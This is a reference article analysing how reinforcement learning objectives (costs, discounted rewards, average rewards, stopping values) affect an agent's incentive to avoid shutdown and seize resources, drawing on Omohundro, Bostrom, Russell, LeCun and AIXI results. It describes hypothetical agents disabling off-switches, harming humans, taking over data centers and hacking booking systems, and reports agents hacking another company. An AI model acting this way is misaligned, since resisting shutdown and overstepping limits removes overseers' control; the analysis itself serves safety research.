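# Does the formal choice of reinforcement learning objective change incentives to seize resources?

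## Three ways to score an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, acts step by step in an environment and receives a number, called a reward, after each action. Over many trials it shifts toward actions that bring better rewards. The designer has to define "better" for the whole sequence of rewards, because one way of acting can be ahead early and behind later. The designer can ask the agent to reach a goal with the smallest total penalty, to collect as much reward as it can with early reward counting for more, or to keep its reward per step high over the long run.

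Since at least 2007, some researchers have argued that a capable agent would have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, almost regardless of its purpose. They usually make this argument about goals in general. For a reinforcement learning agent, though, a goal is a formula, and the three requests above are different formulas. The argument may not hold equally for all of them.

### States, actions and policies

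The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule *P*, and a reward function *r*. At step *t* the agent observes the state *s*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ, receives the reward *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities given by *P* that depend only on the current state and action. A cost is like a reward, except that the agent tries to keep it low.

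A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, possibly with some randomness. A scoring criterion gives every policy an expected score from each starting state, and "optimal" means only that no other policy scores higher from any state. A policy can be optimal by one criterion and poor by another, even in the same environment with the same rewards, so it helps to distinguish the reward function (what each step is worth) from the criterion (how the steps add up).

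Designers rely on the idea that they can express a goal through rewards alone. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this the reward hypothesis and gives the example of a maze in which the agent receives −1 per time step. The shortest way out has the highest total reward, so nobody needs to tell the agent to hurry.

### The three criteria

The maze is a small case of a shortest-path task, in full a stochastic shortest path problem. Guin and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, set it up with a special goal state. Once the agent enters that state it stays there, and every further step costs zero. Writing *c* for the cost of a step and τ for the first time the agent reaches the goal, the score of a policy from state *s* is

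$$C^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Under this formula, the best policy is the one with the lowest total cost on the way to the goal, averaged over chance. The symbol 𝔼 stands for that averaging. The formula has trouble with policies that might never reach the goal. Guin and Bhatnagar assume that every policy gets there eventually. A looser assumption, also common, is that at least one policy reaches the goal and that every loop in which the others could get stuck has a positive total cost.

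The second criterion has no finishing line. It uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, to shrink each reward according to its delay. Writing *r*ₜ for the reward at step *t*, the score is

$$V_{\gamma}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The agent maximizes the total of all future rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by γ. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 90 percent at γ = 0.99. Over an infinite future, the weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The total stays finite however long the agent runs, provided the rewards are bounded.

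The third criterion divides by time:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{H \to \infty} \frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{H-1} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The agent maximizes its average reward per step over *H* steps, as *H* grows without limit. Early gains and losses have no effect on this average in the limit; as *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) puts it, "transient effects vanish". An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 2 per step after that has the same average as one that earns 2 per step from the start.

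To make this limit behave well, Belomestny and colleagues assume that each policy settles into a single long-run pattern of states, wherever it began. An off-switch can break this assumption. If an agent's policy keeps it running, but nothing can restart it once it is off, then the long-run pattern depends on whether it started on or off. The average still makes sense, but the starting state has to be specified.

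Belomestny and colleagues also list a plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, which suits tasks that end on schedule. The question of shutdown and resources depends mostly on the three criteria above.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would probably not expect the choice of objective to matter much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes his "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine optimizes it. Examples include a problem-solver with a cost function and a goal, and a reinforcement learner with a reward function and a discount factor. Russell warns that a sufficiently capable machine of either kind, if given a fixed objective, will acquire physical and computational resources and defend itself against interference.

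### The argument about shutdown and resources

Omohundro (2007) gave an earlier version of that warning in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. The paper argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, illustrated them with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so actions that let someone turn it off score very low by its own measure, and a robot that picks high-scoring actions will avoid them. Similar reasoning applies to resources, because space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a chess goal gives no weight to the harm done to whoever had them before. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*,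 later reduced the argument about staying switched on to a single conditional about chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves formal versions of the claim, defines an action as instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, whereas people can pursue an aim without one, as most do when they file tax returns.

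Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's goal extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can act then to make success more likely, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival.

Even an agent with a limited goal could have reasons to acquire more resources. An agent that cares only about one small region of space could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that plan better and defenses that last longer. Bostrom also considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, with each check adding slightly less certainty than the last. It would stop only if checking had some relevant drawback or if another action scored higher.

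Bostrom notes in another footnote that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from investing in new technology at all. In a further footnote, he considers whether exponential discounting would eventually halt an agent's expansion into space, since the speed of light limits its holdings to polynomial growth. He concludes that it would not, because the present value of resources won in the far future and the present value of the resources spent on the probe that will fetch them shrink toward zero by the same factor. So discounting can matter a good deal when the agent spends resources now for gains later, but hardly at all when the spending and the gains are roughly equally far in the future.

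Some limits on the incentive to seize resources don't depend on discounting. Bostrom acknowledges that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack easy ways to get or use them. The same may be true of agents that face rivals of similar strength.

Russell's version is the best known because it is the shortest: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." His slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, present it as a robot's reasoning. The robot must fetch the coffee and can't do so if dead, so it must disable its off-switch and Taser the other Starbucks customers. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes a passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible* that applies the same reasoning to curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi, and "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer focuses on the exception that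 "more or less" allows. An agent whose goal is to be shut down has no such reason to stay on, though it might still gather power if it needed power to get itself shut down.

Russell has also stated the coffee argument as an MDP in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, even though the model includes no emotion or survival instinct.

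Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, replied that the motive disappears once the coffee has arrived: "You can turn it off." Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun on the subject, doubted that attacking humans would be optimal for a robot that is not omnipotent, since humans retaliate. Russell answered that attacking them is optimal in the MDP as defined.

Russell is right about that MDP, as long as pressing the button loses the agent less expected reward than the risk it removes. Zador's objection amounts to a different MDP, in which pressing the button reduces the agent's reward. LeCun's reply concerns what reward the agent can still get after delivering the coffee, and it seems correct for an agent whose reward ends there. Much of the disagreement is about details of the model, which can be checked, but checking them doesn't settle how a real coffee robot would act.

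### Incentive and behavior

In these arguments, an incentive is a difference between two scores. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the word this way. In its model, a robot can take an action worth *U*, or it can first let a human decide whether to switch it off. Being switched off is worth 0. If the human lets the robot proceed with probability *p*, whatever the value of *U*, then deferring to the human is worth *pU* on average and bypassing the human is worth *U*, so for positive *U* the robot has an incentive of (1−*p*)*U* to bypass. If instead the human switches the robot off exactly when the action would do harm, and the robot maximizes the human's benefit while unsure whether *U* is positive, the robot has an incentive to defer.

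Such a difference depends only on the MDP and the criterion, whether or not anyone builds the robot. A particular trained system may behave differently, because training can miss the optimal policy in several ways. The agent may never have tried the button, may be unable to work out what the button does, or may have learned to pursue something other than the objective its designers wrote down. Conitzer points out that a system with this last problem can look correct in every evaluation and go wrong outside them. The gap between objective and behavior is even clearer in a language model, since the goal in its prompt is only one of the things that shape its output.

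A system might also come to avoid shutdown as an end in itself, even where its official objective gives it no reason to. Conitzer raises this possibility too.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, observes that Bostrom's thesis infers that agents are likely to pursue certain aims from the claim that those aims are useful. The claim about usefulness can be tested by calculation, and the results do not all support Bostrom equally. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to test the thesis on agents with randomly selected desires. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, and some support for Bostrom's conjecture that agents would preserve their desires. The claim about what agents are likely to pursue needs evidence about trained systems. Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies and leave learned policies for future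 work.

### A robot with an off-switch

A single example makes the three criteria easier to compare. It is this reference's own and comes from no published source.

A robot produces 1 unit of work per step. At any time, it can stop work for 20 steps to acquire a machine that permanently adds 1 unit per step, and it can do this as often as it likes. Output falls to zero during each acquisition because the robot has to be present to run its machines. Acquiring the first machine forgoes 20 units of work and raises output to 2 units per step. Acquiring the second forgoes 40 units and raises output to 3 per step. The reward depends only on the units of work produced, not on who owned a machine before the robot acquired it.

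The robot also has an off-switch that people may press at any step. Pressing it ends production and puts the robot in a terminal state, which no action can leave. The robot may be able to make a press less likely, but doing so takes working time.

In the MDP, the state includes how many machines the robot has, how far along it is with the next one, and whether it is on or off. Nothing limits the number of machines, so there are infinitely many states unless someone adds a cap. The shortest-path criterion also needs a goal, which the robot doesn't have yet. A quota of units can serve as the goal, with a penalty of 1 for each step until the robot fills it.

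Later sections score this same robot by each criterion. The set-up deliberately leaves open the score the robot receives for the time after a press turns it off. Zero seems natural because a robot that is off produces nothing. Whether zero is a good score depends on what the robot would have scored by staying on.

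## Minimizing a cost and maximizing a reward

In the coffee debate, Yann LeCun answered Russell that people could turn the robot off once the coffee had arrived. He has also made a broader objection about the mathematical form of the objective. In a tweet that opens the forum post *Yann LeCun*, he imagines "doomers" worrying that a machine designed to maximize utility will inevitably diverge. Engineers tell them to calm down, explaining that they only design machines that minimize costs, that costs have a lower bound at zero, and that minimizing them "can't cause divergence unless you're really stupid."

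The tweet is partly a joke, but LeCun has for years promoted a serious design based on the same idea, and that design is a better argument than the tweet.

### Objective-driven AI

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines an agent made of six modules. One of them, the cost module, computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort". Part of this module is hard-wired, so training can't change it. This part covers things like damage to the agent and violations of built-in rules. Another part learns to predict the hard-wired part's future output. The agent's ultimate goal is to minimize the hard-wired cost "over the long run".

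LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, explains how such an agent would plan. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts the states *s*₁ to *s*ₕ that would follow from a sequence of actions. A task cost measures how far the last state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalize unsafe states anywhere along the way. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

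$$J = C_{\text{task}}(s_h) + \sum_{t=1}^{h} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t).$$

LeCun uses the example of a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The task cost is the distance to Paris, and the planner breaks the trip into smaller problems, such as getting to the airport. Engineers call this kind of planning "model predictive control". LeCun recommends it over reinforcement learning, which he would keep mainly for correcting the agent when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. He concludes that guardrail costs can make these systems "safe by construction".

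This claim is stronger than the one in the tweet. The designer chooses a target that the agent can reach, adds penalties that the agent can't edit, and lets the planner find a route to the target that keeps the penalties low.

LeCun has kept to this position since. In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, covered in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he proposed AI systems that can only act toward the goals people give them, within guardrails. His examples of guardrails ranged from subservience to humans and empathy to not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss planning as specifying a target state and searching for the steps that lead to it. LeCun adds that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". His company, AMI Labs,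 describes its aim as systems that plan actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails".

In October 2026, LeCun took the same view of a series of incidents with AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

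### Changing the sign

Whether minimizing differs from maximizing is a question of algebra. Take any reward *r* and define a cost *c* = −*r*. Each policy's total, discounted total and average then change sign and nothing else. For the discounted case,

$$\min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] = -\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

and the same policy achieves both. If one policy earns a reward of 7 and another earns 5, their costs are −7 and −5. The maximizer picks 7 and the minimizer picks −7, which is the same policy. If disabling an off-switch is part of the best plan for the maximizer, it is part of the best plan for the minimizer too.

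Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also changes nothing. With a factor of 100, the two policies earn 700 and 500. The gap between them is now 200 instead of 2, but the gap between any other two policies has grown by the same factor. (Adding a constant to every reward is less innocent, because it can change how long the agent prefers to keep running.)

So LeCun's machines can't be safe merely because they minimize a cost. The remaining possible reason is that the cost can't fall below zero, but some costs can. Programs that train reinforcement learning agents often minimize the negative of expected reward, which can go as far below zero as the rewards go above it. Even LeCun's 2022 position paper allows the hard-wired cost to be negative when the agent is in a pleasant state.

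A designer can turn any reward that never exceeds some number *r*ₘₐₓ into a cost that never falls below zero by setting *c* = *r*ₘₐₓ − *r*. In a discounted problem that runs forever, each policy's total discounted cost is *r*ₘₐₓ/(1−γ) minus its total discounted reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in which it controls all the servers in a data center, and 0 for every other step. The matching cost is 0 with control and 1 without it. This cost can't fall below 0, and the agent can reach that minimum by taking over the data center and keeping it. Almost anyone worried about an agent that maximizes the reward would be just as worried about one that minimizes the cost.

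### What the lower bound rules out

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "diverge", which can mean that a score becomes infinite, that a learning process fails to settle, or that a machine starts doing harm.

LeCun is right about infinite scores in one direction. When rewards can add up without limit, there may be no best policy, because for every policy there may be another that collects more. If costs are never negative, their total can't fall below zero, so it can't improve without limit. It can still grow without limit, as it does for an agent that incurs a cost of 1 per step and never reaches its goal. Discounting keeps the total finite when rewards are bounded, so a designer doesn't need to switch to costs.

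The bound doesn't guarantee that learning will settle, because that also depends on how far the learner moves at each step. A learner might try to minimize *x*² by repeatedly moving *x* against the slope, which is 2*x*. If each move is 1.5 times the slope, the new value is *x* − 3*x* = −2*x*. Starting from 1, the learner goes to −2, then 4, then −8, while the cost climbs from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64. If each move is a quarter of the slope, *x* halves each time and the same cost function shrinks toward zero.

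Control engineers have a result closer to what LeCun may have in mind. If the remaining cost is zero only at the target and falls at every step, then under standard conditions the system settles at the target. The proof uses the lower bound of zero, but it also relies heavily on the cost falling at every step, which someone has to show. Even then, the proof establishes only that the system settles at the target its designer chose.

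The meaning that matters for the argument about resources is harmful behavior, and the bound does not rule that out. The data center agent causes harm while reducing its cost to zero. LeCun's remark about the rogue agents supports this, since those agents broke into another company's systems while doing what people had asked. He may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented this, but then the safety would come from the sandboxes, regardless of the form of the objective.

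### Paying for a smaller chance of failure

The probability of failing at a task is a cost that can't go below zero. Suppose LeCun's planner has to get someone to Paris by tomorrow, and a plan with one plane ticket fails 1 time in 100. Another plan also holds seats on two later flights and fails 1 time in 1,000. The costs are 0.01 and 0.001, so the planner chooses the second plan unless holding the extra seats adds more than 0.009 to that plan's cost. A planner that maximizes the probability of success compares 0.99 with 0.999 and makes the same choice, with the same threshold.

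Cost here is measured in failed trips. If one failed trip is as bad as losing $10,000, the planner will pay up to $90 for the extra seats. If the cost function leaves out the seats, the planner will hold them because doing so adds nothing to its cost, even though other passengers may need them.

Each further improvement is worth less. If another batch of resources cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten again, it saves 0.0009, and the next saves 0.00009. If each batch carries a penalty of 0.001, the planner acquires the batch that takes the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.001 and then stops. Without a penalty, it always has a reason to acquire another batch.

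The penalty on resources also has to apply however the agent gets them. A planner that is penalized for seats it buys, but not for seats it gets by breaking into the airline's booking system, has a reason to break in. Meta AI's outline does include a cost for wasting energy, which is a penalty of this kind for one resource.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell called his result about the coffee robot "a simple mathematical observation", and it holds whether the robot maximizes a reward or minimizes a cost. Suppose the cost is 1 if the coffee never arrives and 0 if it does, and the only risk is a 2 percent chance that the human switches the robot off first. Pressing the button that disables the human then lowers the expected cost from 0.02 to 0.

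LeCun's slides allow for different ways of handling chance, which give different results. The simplest version of his planner predicts a single future for each plan. If it predicts that both travel plans end in Paris, both have a task cost of zero, and the planner gains nothing from the extra seats. LeCun's claim fits this planner well, but only because the planner ignores risk, which would make it bad at planning trips.

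He also describes planners that consider many possible futures and plan for either the average or the worst case. Planning for the average gives the thresholds above. In the worst case, both travel plans fail, so a worst-case planner is indifferent to the extra seats. But pressing the coffee robot's button removes the only way to fail, which lowers the worst-case cost from 1 to 0. A worst-case planner therefore has a much larger incentive to press it than an average-case planner, whose incentive is 0.02.

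### The reply about convexity

The forum post *Yann LeCun* follows the tweet with a reply arguing that the real distinction is between convex and non-convex optimization. The reply also argues that a cost function for practical work probably won't reach zero, because some outcomes require trade-offs or scarce resources, and that reasoning backward from such costs gives an agent the usual instrumental incentives.

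A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum is then the lowest point anywhere, which makes the minimum easier to find but doesn't make it safe. Suppose that an agent with *x* units of resources fails with probability *e*⁻ˣ. This function is convex and never falls below zero, but it has no minimum because one more unit always lowers it. If the agent's objective is to minimize this function, with no penalty for acquiring resources, it would want an unlimited amount. Convexity therefore seems irrelevant to whether an agent has an incentive to seize resources.

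The reply is more convincing when the agent can't reach zero cost, although the coffee robot shows that a reachable zero can be dangerous too. An unreachable zero can also be harmless. If a task depends on a fair coin toss that the agent can't influence, the probability of failure stays at one half and extra resources are useless. An agent's incentive to take something depends on whether having it would lower the expected cost by more than the act of taking it would add.

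### Guardrails as part of the cost

LeCun could answer that pressing the button should violate a guardrail. In the coffee example, this works if the penalty is above 0.02. More generally, if the task cost always lies between 0 and 1, a designer can set the penalty for a violation above 1. No improvement on the task could then outweigh a violation that is certain to occur, because the task cost can fall by at most 1.

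This is an advantage of bounded objectives that the tweet doesn't mention. But it depends on a bound for the whole task, and a bound on each step may not be enough. If an agent can incur a cost of up to 1 per step forever, its total discounted cost can be as high as 100 at γ = 0.99, so the penalty would have to be above 100. Without discounting, no finite penalty for a single violation is sure to be enough. A designer gets the same advantage from a maximizer whose total reward has upper and lower limits.

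Plans that only risk a violation are harder to deter than plans that are certain to cause one. Suppose the penalty for injuring someone is 5, and a faster route to the airport injures someone 1 time in 1,000. The expected penalty is 0.005. If the faster route lowers the chance of missing the flight by 0.009, an average-case planner will take it.

The phrase "subject to" in AMI Labs' description suggests a stricter design, in which the planner discards unsafe plans before comparing costs. The planner then can't trade safety for success, but someone must still decide how much risk makes a plan unsafe, because a limit of zero would rule out nearly every drive to the airport.

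Either design protects only against the harms that its guardrails cover and its world model predicts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of research on this kind of planning, treats coverage and prediction as separate problems. A designer may leave a harm out of the objective, in which case perfect predictions won't help. Or the objective may include the harm while the model underestimates it. The survey concludes that a plan can satisfy the agent's internal cost condition without being safe in either respect.

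*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum analysis of LeCun's 2022 paper, criticizes him for mentioning guardrail costs without specifying them. His 2025 examples partly answer this criticism. The kitchen knife rule is specific enough for an engineer to try to write as a formula, but it doesn't address resources. Subservience to humans would cover both resources and shutdown, but it is much harder to formalize. LeCun also lists planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

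*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied guardrails that use a world model's predictions in language-model agents, which are programs that act by generating text and commands. Giving the predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Letting them constrain the agent's actions could help, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the agents sometimes completed fewer tasks. This is only indirect evidence against LeCun's proposal, because his planner would be a different kind of system, but it suggests that the claim of "safe by construction" needs testing.

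### A zero that the agent can reach

LeCun and Manyika discuss the need for a part of the machine that checks whether a proposed answer is good. LeCun says it might check "Is this a solution to my equation?" or "Is it the shortest path between cities?" Both problems have a cost that can't be negative. In the first, the cost is the equation's error, which is exactly zero when the answer is right, so the machine can check the answer and stop. In the second, it is the length of the route, which is never zero unless the cities are in the same place, and the length alone doesn't show whether a shorter route exists. A machine looking for the shortest route may therefore have a use for more computing power until it can prove that it has found it.

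Sometimes an agent reaches zero cost but can't be certain that it has. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, can recount its paperclips many times, and its expected cost will still be slightly above zero. In other tasks, the agent has to keep the cost at zero. A heating system that incurs a cost whenever a room is too cold may have the temperature exactly right today and still lower its expected future cost by getting a backup generator.

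LeCun's point does hold for a goal that the agent can fully meet. Suppose the agent has reached its target and knows it, nothing can undo the result, and every later cost is zero. Its expected remaining cost is then zero and no action can lower it, so the agent gains nothing by staying on or acquiring anything. LeCun described this situation when he said that people could turn the coffee robot off.

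The bound has a weaker effect before that point. Since no plan can cost less than zero, the agent can never gain more than the cost it still expects to incur. A travel planner with a failure probability of 0.001 won't accept an added cost above 0.001 for any improvement, however many resources it could acquire. For the data center agent, which might otherwise incur a cost of 1 per step for a very long time, the same limit is too high to be very reassuring.

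The same holds for a maximizer that can no longer earn or lose any reward. But the agent in Meta AI's outline might keep acting even though it minimizes a cost. After it arrives in Paris, it would still be minimizing its long-run discomfort, which includes damage to itself.

An agent that gains nothing from resources may still be indifferent to taking them. If its cost is already zero, doing nothing and seizing a data center are equally good as long as neither adds to the cost, and the objective doesn't determine which the agent will choose. A small cost for every action would break the tie in favor of doing nothing.

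## The score for being stopped

An agent makes the same choices whether it maximizes a reward or minimizes the negative of that reward. But adding the same number to every reward can reverse those choices if the agent has some control over when the run ends.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) illustrates this with a small maze that gives a reward of −1 per step. Adding 2 to every reward gives the agent +1 per step, so its best behavior changes from hurrying to the exit to never reaching it. A five-step route then scores 5 instead of −5, and fifty steps of wandering score 50 instead of −50.

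This can't happen when all runs from a given state have the same length. In a task that always takes ten steps, adding 2 to every reward raises every policy's total by 20, so the ranking stays the same. It also can't happen in a discounted task that never ends, because every policy gains 2/(1−γ).

### Shifting the rewards but not the zero

The robot with the off-switch produces 1 unit of work per step. Leaving aside the machines it could acquire, staying on forever is worth *r*/(1−γ), where *r* is its reward per step. With *r* = 1 and γ = 0.99, that comes to 100. If the robot scores nothing after a press, stopping is worth 0, so it has a reason to avoid the press.

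Now subtract a constant *k* from the reward for every step of operation. The robot compares

$$\frac{r-k}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{with} \quad 0,$$

so stopping is best whenever *k* is greater than *r*. With *k* = 2, staying on is worth −100, and the robot has a reason to get someone to press the switch. The work and the switch are the same as before.

The reversal happens because the subtraction skipped the time after the press. Suppose the robot also receives a reward *d* for every step it spends switched off. Stopping is then worth *d*/(1−γ), and staying on beats it by

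$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma} - \frac{d}{1-\gamma} = \frac{r-d}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subtracting *k* from both *r* and *d* leaves the gap between them unchanged. The robot's incentive to avoid or seek shutdown therefore depends on how its reward for running compares with its reward for being off, not on whether either reward is positive.

In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this for tasks without randomness that give the same reward *r* at every step. Longer runs score better if the stopping value is below *r*/(1−γ), and shorter runs score better if it is above. They recommend tuning the stopping value, lowering it to keep an agent away from terminal states and raising it to draw the agent toward them.

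The gap also determines how much work the robot will give up to avoid a press. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people will press the switch, and the robot can prevent this by spending some steps without working. If being off is worth 0, accepting the risk is worth 90, and the robot will give up as many as 10 steps of work to remove it. If the robot receives 0.9 per step while off, accepting the risk is worth 99, and giving up one step to remove it is also worth 99.

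Subtracting more than *r* from every step's reward may not make stopping best if the robot can acquire resources. Suppose it can acquire one machine, which takes 20 steps and doubles its output, and we subtract 1.5 from every step's reward while leaving the value of stopping at 0. Without the machine, staying on is worth −50. With it, the robot receives −1.5 per step for 20 steps and 0.5 per step after that, for a total value of about 14, so it would acquire the machine rather than stop. An offset makes stopping best only if it is large enough to make every other plan worth less than stopping, including plans that involve gathering resources first.

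A designer can add a constant to the reward at each step without changing the best policies by correcting for it at the end of the run. This follows from a theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 and that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), and add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Along any run, these additions cancel except at the two ends, so the best policies stay the same. In tasks that can end, it is enough to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. Setting Φ to −*c*/(1−γ) in every other state then adds a constant *c* to each step except the one that ends the run, which receives *c*/(1−γ) instead. For an offset of −2 at γ = 0.99, this is a one-time penalty of 200 for stopping.

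### An agent that treats missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found the same dependence in AIXI, a much more general kind of agent. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an idealized agent, and no computer could run it exactly. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

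Some of these programs never produce the next observation, and no general method can find them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible one 0.3, leaving 0.1 unassigned. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies at that step. An agent of this kind chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so if no observation comes, it can't act again. Writing *h* for the history so far, *a* for the action, *e* for the next observation and reward, and ν for the agent's model of the environment, the probability of death is

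$$L_{\nu}(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

They compare this with a more familiar picture of death, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second environment that assigns the missing probability to a "death-state" with a reward of 0 at every step. Their Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in both environments, since the second only adds terms multiplied by zero. An agent that models the world with semimeasures thus behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even if nobody specified that reward.

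The next two results concern a version of the agent that already knows its environment. Theorem 7 shows that if rewards are never negative, the agent won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and another is worth more. (The theorem excludes situations in which every action is worth 0.) Theorem 8 shows that if rewards are always negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because death is still worth 0 and everything else is worth less. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

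Such a shift normally makes no difference to an agent that runs forever. It matters here because the agent collects the added constant only while it is alive. Adding *c* to every reward changes a policy's score by

$$c \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \, \Pr(\text{still alive at step } t).$$

If survival is certain, the sum is 1/(1−γ) for every policy. Otherwise, policies that risk death gain less from a positive *c* and lose less from a negative one.

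An example from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a small shift in rewards can change which policy an agent prefers. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 2, but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. With the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always playing safe scores 1 and always taking the risk scores ⅔. If 0.6 is subtracted from both rewards, playing safe scores 0.40 and taking the risk scores about 0.47. Both rewards are still positive, but the agent now prefers the policy that will almost surely kill it. Theorem 7 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only actions that lead to certain death.

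AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can only observe what it survives, so each risky step it survives raises its confidence that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues show that its estimate of the probability of death on its actual path tends to zero, even if the true risk stays high (Theorems 10 and 11). It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, if it never jumps. How hard such an agent would work to avoid shutdown therefore depends on its beliefs about the danger as well as on its stopping value.

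The authors tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that preferred to be dead would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further, so nobody would have to specify a danger threshold in advance. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard, that giving it a safe way to end its run would be hard, and that agents people can build may behave differently. The robot that would rather acquire a machine than stop suggests another problem, since a capable agent might find a way to raise its rewards above zero.

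Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they think it is as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. An agent can plan under such ignorance by assuming the worst continuation. When the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same scores as a death-state with a reward of 0. In their example the lowest reward is 1, so the missing future counts as 1 per step and always taking the risk scores 4/3, which beats playing safe. Adding a constant to every reward changes the lowest reward by the same amount, so it can't change this agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies so much pessimism. They also note that if the missing probability does mean death, someone has to assign a value to histories that end.

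### Why "cost" and "reward" suggest different attitudes to stopping

People usually write both costs and rewards as positive numbers. If the score after stopping is zero, an agent that minimizes a cost of 1 per step does best by stopping, while an agent that maximizes a reward of 1 per step does best by continuing. This difference comes from where zero lies relative to the per-step scores, not from the words "cost" and "reward".

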